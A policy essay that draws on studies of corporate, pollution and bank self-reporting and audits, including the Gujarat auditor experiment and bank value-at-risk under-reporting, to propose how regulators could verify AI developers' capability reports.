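CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, is the closest precedent for STREAM. A group of medical researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996. It contains narrow questions, such as how the researchers chose the number of participants and who knew which patients were getting which treatment. Many medical journals endorse it, and some make authors submit a completed checklist with their papers.

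Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. Reports in journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was that trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how the people enrolling patients were kept from knowing which treatment came next. Someone who knew could steer healthier patients towards the new drug.

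The comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and better journals may have both endorsed it and attracted more careful authors. Few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences, and several of the reviewers had helped to develop CONSORT. The review also measured only the completeness of the reports, not the quality of the trials.

But CONSORT reports don't seem to have filled up with filler the way risk factor sections have. Part of the reason is surely that CONSORT's questions are narrow. "How did you conceal the allocation?" is harder to answer with boilerplate than "What are your most significant risks?" Editors can also refuse a paper until the authors have answered, whereas an SEC letter usually arrives after investors have already read the report. An AI regulator that wants the same result would need the power to send back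 inadequate reports.

### What AI reports can borrow

Most of the detectable information in risk factor sections was in the numbers, and tagged figures are comparable only because accounting standards define them. This suggests that AI reports should include the number of attempts, the hours spent on elicitation, and the scores with and without safeguards, each with a fixed definition.

Asking only for "specific" reports would be a mistake. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* describes experiments in which specific detail about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable, while specific detail about its consequences made them less willing. A developer could likewise reassure officials with a vivid account of how an attack would unfold, without giving them a better idea of whether its model could help someone carry it out.

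A report should name the earlier model, the rival model and the human group used for comparison, and the next report should keep the same ones where possible. The filings give weaker support for this recommendation, since Hope and colleagues couldn't show that names mattered by themselves. The better argument comes from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the results looked much more worrying once Reed and colleagues had added human scores.

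**An account of changes** is probably the most useful thing to borrow. Developers release models every few months, and each report is so long that an official could easily miss that a test has been dropped. The EU's Code already calls for developers to report what has materially changed the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a test-by-test comparison. The invented entries below show what one might look like for the successor to Heron 2, the imaginary model from the section on prescribed reports.

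| What the developer must state | Invented entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Both models' scores on the same test | Virology: Heron 2 scored 41%, Heron 3 scored 55% |
| Changes in the conditions | Heron 3 had 40 minutes per question; Heron 2 had 20 |
| The old model's score under the new conditions | 47% |
| Tests dropped or replaced | We replaced the protocol-writing test, on which Heron 3 scored 96%. On the harder version, Heron 2 scored 31% and Heron 3 scored 58% |
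| Changes in thresholds | None |
| Change in the verdict | From "cannot rule the capability out" to "capability present" |

The third row matters most because nobody could separate the effect of the extra time from that of the new model without rerunning the old one. Heron 3 scored 14 points higher than Heron 2 on the virology test, but six of those points came from the extra time and only eight from the new model. Rerunning the old model also allows comparisons over time to continue when a test becomes too easy, because the old model's score on the harder version links the two tests. This takes some computing time and requires the developer to keep the old model available.

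A developer with nothing to report could still write "no material changes". A reader can check that claim against the previous report, so it is less of a problem than "no concern".

### What doesn't carry over

The studies of company filings needed thousands of reports to detect small effects. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each publishes a few reports a year. If they all changed their wording after a new law, nobody could tell from statistics alone whether the law was responsible. The usual measures of boilerplate would also work poorly, because six companies are too few to show which phrases are standard.

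Having so few companies also makes enforcement easier. The SEC can't examine every risk factor section closely, but a modest team could read every frontier model report in full and question the developer about each vague answer. Boilerplate grew in company filings under rules that the SEC lacked the time to enforce closely, so it is a weaker argument against prescriptive rules where regulators have that time.

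Losing market prices as a test is a more serious problem. Researchers judged risk factors mainly by whether share prices moved, since investors gain or lose money depending on how well they read them. No such price exists for the danger of an AI model. Some developers have listed shares, but an alarming biology result might lower the share price because investors expect regulation, or raise it because they see a very capable model. People outside the company would bear most of the harm from an attack, so the share price would not reflect that harm.

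AI developers may also have stronger reasons for secrecy than most companies. Hope and colleagues used research spending to measure how much a company had to lose by revealing details. Companies that spent more wrote less specific sections, and specific wording was linked to market reactions only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers spend very heavily on research, so on this evidence they will be vague wherever a rule allows it, and requiring a heading alone will produce less information from them than it did from the average listed company.

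Finally, capability tests go out of date, so a regulator can't fix their definitions as it can for revenue, which means much the same thing from year to year.

### How to find out

Capability reports have no market price to test them against, but an experiment could use a retest instead. A government institute would ask developers to describe the same tests of the same model twice, once in their own format and once under prescribed questions. It would give each version to different experts, who would predict the scores an independent assessor would later get by rerunning the tests with strong elicitation. If readers of the prescribed version made clearly better predictions, the format would have produced information. If they did no better, the extra answers would be filler, however complete they looked. Hope and colleagues did something similar with Morgan Stanley's analysts, except that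 here the institute would control who read which version.

Developers selling in both California and Europe already write something like the two versions. They publish a summary in their own format and write a model report under the EU's headings. But the EU report is confidential, and developers may be franker in it for that reason alone. In the experiment, both versions should go to the same officials under the same promise of confidentiality.

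A cheaper test, which needs no new evaluations, is to take the written verdicts from five reports, remove the names and scores, and ask experts to match each verdict to the results behind it. Random guessing would get one right on average, so if experts did no better, the verdicts would be boilerplate.

Whoever runs either test should repeat it after several years. Risk factors looked informative in their first three years, so a study that stopped then would have missed the later decline.

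## How accurate are self-reported numbers, and what do audits change?

Most of the useful information in company filings was in the numbers, but numbers help a regulator only if they are accurate, and companies often have a reason to want them low. Researchers have checked some of the figures that factories and banks report to regulators against evidence the companies didn't control, such as air-monitor readings, satellite data and later losses.

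### Pollution by estimate

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 11023*, first covered manufacturing plants that had at least ten full-time employees and made, processed or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical during the year. Each July, plants report on the previous year. They must also report how they manage their chemical waste, according to *EPCRA 313 Questions and Answers* (2024), a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the programme.

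The law lets a plant report data it already collects under other laws or, where it has none, a reasonable estimate, so the plant doesn't have to measure anything new. The list now includes about 770 chemicals, and some escape through leaks and open tanks as well as chimneys, so measuring them continuously would be very expensive. Estimates are less precise, but they let the programme cover far more plants and chemicals.

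In its guidance for industry, the EPA assigns a code to each method of determining how much of a chemical a plant released. Code M means that the plant monitored or measured the release. Code C means a mass balance, in which the plant subtracts the amount of the chemical it can account for from the amount it started with and treats the rest as released. With this method, a small error in the amount accounted for can cause a large error in the reported release. A plant that used 100,000 pounds of solvent and believes 98,000 pounds went into its products will report a release of 2,000 pounds. If its figure for the products is off by up to 1%, the true release could be from about 1,000 to 3,000 pounds.

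*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured by EPA pollution monitors. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in concentrations. A mismatch at one site proves little, because monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many large sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce it. Where the monitored concentrations of a chemical showed a similar decline from low digits to high ones, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to show it too. The reports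 for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not show it, and they concluded that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals. The test can't distinguish deliberate misreporting from careless guessing, since a manager who writes "500 pounds" every year would also distort the digits.

Passing a Benford's Law test is weak evidence of accuracy. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested total releases from 7,684 sites, found the expected pattern of digits, and took this as a sign that there was no widespread error or manipulation. That conclusion is too strong. The analysis pooled all the chemicals, which could hide bad figures for lead. And if every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the digits would still follow the law, because the pattern doesn't depend on scale.

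The lead figures may also have become more accurate. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, built on the same digit test and found an improvement over time, which they call a puzzle. The inventory's figures seem usable as rough estimates but unreliable for at least some chemicals at some times. Part of the reported fall in pollution that is credited to the programme may therefore not be real.

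### Checking chimneys from space

Automatic measurement should leave less room for guessing. By the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to post hourly readings from their chimney monitors on public websites. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", which were densely populated and badly polluted.

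Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements, which plant managers could not alter. They had data on 256 plants in four provinces, but for the satellite comparison they used 35 fairly isolated plants, where most of the sulphur dioxide overhead probably came from the plant itself.

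| Where the plants were | New limit (mg/m³) | Fall reported by the plants | Fall seen by the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 33% | 21% |
| Key regions | 50 | 51% | None |

(These are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls. In ordinary terms the 51% is about 40%.)

In the other regions, the two sources agreed even more closely when Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, and both showed a fall of about 27%. In the key regions, the plants reported their largest improvement, but the satellite data showed none. That result comes from only a few plants, and falsification isn't the only possible explanation, because a plant could have shifted production to boilers without monitors. But there were other suspicious signs. Some plants in key regions stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying their pollution controls weren't working properly, and then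 reported much better compliance when the data resumed. The penalty for falsifying data had also historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

Many plants in the key regions also reported breaking the new limit, with reported compliance there falling from 100% to around 50% after the deadline, so manipulation was far from universal. A regulator should still have used some of the data, without trusting it equally everywhere.

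### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have more discretion than power plants, because they report the output of a model they built themselves. Regulators require a bank to fund itself partly with its owners' money, called equity capital, so that it can absorb losses. For a large bank's trading business, the required amount depends on a figure called value at risk. At the usual 99% level, this is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A lower figure reduces the capital requirement, which saves the bank money.

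Regulators can check a bank's reported value at risk afterwards by counting "exceptions", the days on which the bank lost more than that amount. A bank that reports honestly from an accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky it is. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these counts for 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter, so the banks' reports appeared accurate.

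The average was misleading because banks had overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. They had 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis, and 0.15 afterwards.

Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average, because an unexpected crash would raise the number of exceptions even at honest banks. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, about twice the overall average. A higher capital requirement hurts a bank most when its equity is low. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, after a bank's shares had done badly, and when the whole financial system was under stress. Begley and colleagues conclude that the reported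 figures become "least informative precisely when they matter the most".

Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether the weaker banks simply had worse models. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in a "green" zone, and a fifth puts it in a "yellow" zone with closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank already in the yellow zone faces much of that burden, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. It's hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that point.

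*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) found a similar problem with loans in Germany. From 2007, large banks there could set their capital requirements using their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new system and others still waiting. The paper compared different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Banks whose capital requirements depended on the estimate tended to report a lower chance of default than banks whose requirements did not.

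The approved models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates, in both good and bad years. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was greater than they had reported. The gap was wider where the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs itself. In the published version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) add that banks with more to gain under-reported more.

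Supervisors had examined and approved every one of these models, but banks could still get low numbers out of them. Approving an AI developer's testing method in advance may therefore not solve the problem either. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova describe one way banks can get low numbers from an approved method. Banks choose how to simulate losses and how much past data to use, and those with low equity choose less conservative methods. An AI developer has much the same freedom if it chooses how many attempts and which tools to give its model when it tests it.

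### The auditors of Gujarat

When regulators doubt the numbers they receive, they often require an audit. The best evidence on whether audits work comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat had required yearly environmental audits since 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons each year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the Board could ban them for false reports.

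Few people believed the audit results. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely read them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed up on them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings.

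The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009, Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
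- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and with the same methods.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true share was 59%. They reported readings just below the limit for most plants.

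| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, which made a nearly useless set of figures fairly informative. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

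Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. These firms also reported more truthfully under the new system, which rewarded accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the Board was most likely to act on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of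 cases where the excess was under half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment shows only the effect of the whole package. It doesn't show that random assignment or central payment works by itself, so a legislature that adopted only one of them couldn't count on the 80% result.

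Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Some auditors under the old system also became more accurate soon after a college rechecked one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

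Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have helped, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depends on the others. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally rechecks the readings.

The same economists ran a second experiment alongside this one, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. In 2018 they reported that compliance had risen only slightly. The Board punished extreme polluters, and inspectors found more of them when they chose which plants to visit than when the visits were random. The extra inspections therefore did little, because many went to plants the Board would not punish.

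The United States took a different approach to financial audits, adding oversight of auditors but still letting companies choose and pay them. After several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI modeled on this board. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't.

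Inspecting auditors seems to do some good even when their clients still pay them. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted the board's inspectors and some in countries that did not. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways.

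The inspected firms can also try to cheat the inspectors. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to examine and improved the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Unannounced visits, like those by the colleges in Gujarat, make this kind of preparation harder.

### Building the same system for AI

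Illinois's new audit law resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one, because the developer picks and pays the auditor.

Random assignment would be harder with so few assessors. If only two organisations can competently test a model for biological weapons risk, a draw between them is hardly random, and one may have to withdraw because it already works for the developer. But assignment would still stop the developer from rejecting a strict assessor or dismissing one after a bad result, which is most of its value. A new assessor also needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need that kind of time, so a regulator could assign an assessor for, say, three years and then require a change.

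Pooled fees look easier. Each developer would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and the fund would pay assessors a fixed rate. That rate has to cover the cost of thorough work. In Gujarat, the low price of audits was evidence that they weren't being done properly. An AI regulator should estimate what a thorough test costs and be suspicious of any assessor who charges much less.

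Copying the repeat measurements would mean having a second body rerun some of the tests after the developer and its assessor had filed their results. Rerunning a random fifth of the tests would often miss misreported results. Suppose a report contains 40 tests and the developer has misreported four of them. Rerunning eight at random would catch at least one about 61% of the time. If the developer misreported only one, the chance falls to 20%, and that one could be the test that decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. A sensible rule would require rerunning all the decisive tests and a random sample of the others. This also fits the second Gujarat experiment, where inspectors did best when they could choose their targets.

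All of this depends on logs, so a developer should have to keep the prompts, the outputs, the exact version of the model and every run, including those it abandoned. It should also have to explain any gaps, since the missing weeks of data at Chinese power plants were a warning sign. The inventory's method codes are also worth copying. A developer could mark each score as measured on the released model, measured on an earlier version, or inferred from other results, so that readers would know which scores to question.

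### A chimney and a model

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same spot with the same instruments and expect roughly the same reading. Some AI results are even easier to check, because a developer can store a model and run it again unchanged months later, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. If a rerun of an automated test with the same prompts and tools gives a much higher score than the developer reported, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

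But the colleges were measuring something that had a true value on the day, whereas a capability score has no true value independent of the elicitation used to produce it. A checker who copied Anthropic's set-up for Sonnet 3.6 would probably have got the same low score, and METR got a score more than twice as high. An exact copy of the Gujarat system would therefore catch developers who misreport their results but miss those who honestly report results from weak tests.

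The way Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy would also need to change for AI. An auditor there lost money if its readings differed too much from the colleges' readings. An AI assessor shouldn't lose money for drawing out a hidden ability that a less skilled checker missed, so the penalty should apply only when the checker finds more ability than the assessor did. But a checker with ten times the budget will nearly always find more, so both would need similar resources.

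Tests that involve people are harder to repeat. A second run of Anthropic's virology trial would need new biologists, who might be more or less skilled than the first group. For such studies, auditors may be able to do no more than check the records and how the company recruited participants.

In these respects, an AI developer is more like a bank than a factory. Both report the result of a procedure that involves many choices, and both know more about those choices than the regulator does. Bank supervisors can rely on the market to test the reported figure every trading day. Nothing tests a capability report so often, but a regulator could similarly count exceptions, which would be cases where someone gets a released model to do something its developer had reported it couldn't do. Some exceptions would be innocent, because people keep finding better ways to use old models. To allow for this,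 the regulator could compare developers over the same period, as Begley and colleagues did with banks, so that general progress affected all of them alike. It would then check more closely any developer whose models regularly turned out more capable than reported.

A count like this would be slow, and nobody should wait for a catastrophe to add to it. It would also miss abilities that people had a reason to hide. The digit test and the search for results just under the limit would help even less, because both need hundreds of reports, and AI developers publish only a few each year.

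### What would settle it

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AI developers' reported scores comparable to the 29% in Gujarat. A government institute could produce one fairly cheaply. The institute would draw a random sample of automated tests from recent reports, get the logs and exact model versions, and rerun each test as the developer described it. If nearly all the scores matched, misreporting would be a minor problem and the money for audits would be better spent on stronger retests. If many reported scores were too low, records checks would be urgent.

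Regulators would need an experiment to find out whether it matters who picks and pays the assessor. There are too few developers to divide into two groups, as Duflo and colleagues did with industrial plants, but a regulator could instead randomly assign each new model's tests to three groups. In the first, an assessor chosen and paid by the developer would check the results. The second would be the same, except that the assessor would know a government team might recheck its work, much as American financial auditors do. In the third, the regulator would assign the assessor and a central fund would pay. The government team would then retest a sample from every group with the same generous budget and measure how far its scores exceeded the reported ones.

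Six developers, each filing three reports a year with 20 suitable tests per report, would supply 360 tests a year, not far short of the number of plants in the Gujarat experiment. Tests from one company aren't independent, so they would provide weaker evidence than 360 independent tests, and the experiment might have to run for several years. But it could separate the effect of rechecking from the effect of assignment and payment, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do. The retests would have to include models close to a danger threshold, because the banks' figures looked accurate on average but were inaccurate when the banks had most to lose.

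## What changes when results are published rather than kept confidential?

Publishing a developer's results can make a difference in three ways. Outsiders may find mistakes that officials missed. Investors, journalists or voters may press the company to do better. The company may also improve before it publishes anything, because its managers fear bad press or because they learned something from compiling the report.

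A confidential report can have some of these effects too, because having to measure something may lead a company to improve, regardless of who reads the result. But if the company improves because it fears bad publicity, the law has to require publication.

The evidence that outsiders correct AI reports consists of a few anecdotes, such as the Midas Project's discovery of OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Nobody seems to have counted such corrections, or worked out how many of them officials would have made without publication. Researchers have studied pressure and anticipation much more closely, mainly in work on pollution and drinking water.

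### The first toxic release figures

The EPA published the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether they were new information to journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. On the day of the release, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. That is a small loss for a large manufacturer, and investors may have worried more about lawsuits and clean-up costs than about the pollution itself.

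*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most that day later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries, as one would expect if pressure from investors works. But the emissions figures were the companies' own estimates, which weren't always accurate, so an embarrassed company could have lowered its estimate without cutting its emissions. A company that had just had an unusually dirty year would also tend to emit less afterwards, whatever happened to its share price.

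Published figures put pressure on a company only if someone passes them on. Using data on 25,523 plants, Campa (2012) found in *Press and Leaks* that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. Frontier AI developers get plenty of coverage, but a reporter on deadline may miss the most important result in a 200-page system card.

### Telling customers what the state already knew

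The inventory created information that nobody had before. Drinking water reporting in the United States is a closer match to the choice between publication and confidentiality, because water suppliers already had to report violations of safety standards to their state. In 1996 Congress made them tell their customers as well, in a yearly report with a standard format. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999.

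Water suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could make it available locally. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that mailing the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the rule, a large supplier averaged about one violation every two years.

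In a later commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suggested that suppliers feared a political reaction. Market pressure was unlikely because households can't easily switch to another water company. Suppliers also already had the data, so they should have learned nothing new by compiling it for customers.

A national study made this explanation less convincing. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, followed 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. Systems serving more than 500 people had to publish their reports, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide a copy on request. The study matched systems above that threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed after 1998. Publication cut health violations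 by about 33%, or roughly four a year for every hundred systems, and the effect lasted through the end of the data in 2001.

Mailing the report had no consistent extra effect. One method found a benefit from mailing but none from posting the report online, and another found the reverse. There was also no consistent sign that suppliers responded more to customers who were richer, better educated or more likely to vote Democratic. One would expect some such pattern if suppliers had improved because they feared complaints. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that operators learned to run their systems better, but the study could not test this directly.

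Larger systems may account for most of the estimated 33% effect, which was no longer detectable when the study left out systems serving more than 10,000 people and controlled more flexibly for size. The estimate also compares publication with providing a copy on request, rather than with secrecy.

Learning alone still doesn't easily explain the result, since these suppliers had been reporting violations to the state for years without the same improvement. Having to tell the public seems to have made operators pay attention, even if few customers read the reports. For AI, this supports publishing at least the main results, but not every detail.

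### Why a bank regulator might keep quiet

The most developed argument for keeping results confidential comes from banking. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. After the financial crisis, the United States published each bank's results from its 2009 test. One purpose of such tests is to reduce investors' uncertainty, which makes them more willing to put money into banks (Dogra and Rhee, 2017).

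Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, favour publishing bank stress test results on balance because they think it makes the financial system more stable. Publication lets investors demand better terms from a risky bank and lets everyone see whether the regulator is too lenient. But investors may overreact to bad news, and in the worst case depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank that would otherwise have survived. Banks may also make poor decisions in order to pass, and traders may stop doing their own research, which gives the regulator a useful second opinion.

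*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, 2018) models a subtler harm from publication. In an invented example, a hundred banks each hold one asset and must sell it for at least $100 million to stay in business. Half of the assets are worth $130 million and half $80 million, but nobody knows which are which, so buyers pay the average of $105 million and every bank survives. If the regulator publishes the true values, the 50 banks with $80 million assets fail.

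In a recession, the same assets might be worth $120 million at a strong bank and $60 million at a weak one. The average is now $90 million, so if the regulator discloses nothing, all the banks fail. Full disclosure saves the 50 strong ones. The regulator can save more banks by publishing a list of 75 "sound" banks that includes all the strong ones and 25 of the weak ones. Banks on that list have assets worth $100 million on average, so all 75 survive.

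The argument for keeping banks' results confidential doesn't carry over to AI. A weak bank becomes safer when buyers can't tell it from a strong one, but a dangerous model stays just as dangerous when a vague report makes it look harmless. The closest equivalent to a bank run would be attackers flocking to whichever model scored highest on a weapons test. A developer can prevent much of that by strengthening its safeguards before it publishes, whereas a bank can't repair its finances quickly.

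The worry that banks will prepare for the test also applies to AI developers. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the Federal Reserve publish each bank's exposures in detail but keep its test models secret, so that banks don't "study to the test". An AI developer can prepare even more directly, by training its next model on the test questions.

Publishing results could also make companies less frank. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* argues that publishing routine yearly bank examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. A capability report is more like one of these examinations than like a stress test, because it depends on what the company is willing to tell the regulator.

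Studies of published bank stress tests are fairly reassuring. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that by the time the 2009 results came out, investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that prices moved more and trading was heavier around the publication of results, especially for riskier banks. It found no sign that analysts had stopped doing their own research. Most of these researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they were assessing their own institution's policy.

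No bank run followed the publication of the 2009 stress test results. But the government had promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise enough privately, so this is poor evidence of what publishing bad results would do without such a promise. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a Covid-19 stress test in 2020, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure".

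### How a confidential system fills with noise

Secrecy doesn't guarantee frank or useful reports. American banks that think a customer may be laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The customer isn't told about the report.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains how a mandatory reporting system can go wrong. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that later turns out to be money laundering, but doesn't penalise needless reports. Every transfer could conceivably be laundering, and a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports transfers it doesn't really suspect.

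Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, ten of which are laundering. Its staff correctly suspect nine of the ten and wrongly suspect 99 of the others. A report costs $100 to file, and the government eventually uncovers one laundered transfer in ten. (These numbers are invented, and Takáts also lets the government choose how hard to investigate.)

| Fine for each missed case | What the bank reports | Reports that are right |
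|---|---|---|
| Under $12,000 | Nothing | None |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | The 108 transfers it suspects | 1 in 12 |
| Over $892,000 | All 1,000 transfers | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the government would do just as well by picking transfers at random. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. With a fine of $5 million, for example, a fee of $1,000 would stop the bank from reporting transfers it doesn't suspect, but the bank would still have a strong incentive to report the rest.

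He found American data consistent with the theory. Fines had risen and banks were filing more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, describe a similar pattern of more reports and worse information in most of the countries they compared. The Netherlands had fewer reports and better information, which they attribute partly to its legal culture.

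FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million in 2022. In October 2025, FinCEN clarified what banks have to report, and a Treasury official warned in the announcement against "overwhelming the system with noise".

The system seems to work fairly well for looking up people investigators already suspect, but poorly for alerting them to new suspects. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in 2025 began with a filing from this system, which also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. In 88.6% of new cases, though, the main subject already had at least one filing. These figures come from agencies with an interest in defending the system, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024) found that gaps in the data make it hard to know whether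 efforts against financial crime are effective.

Stricter supervision can also lead banks to file more high-quality reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that were inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that were not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, both high-quality and poor, mainly where the inspection led to some action against the bank. The researchers worked for the two authorities that carried out the inspections, which gave them a possible interest in the result but also access to the detailed data the study needed.

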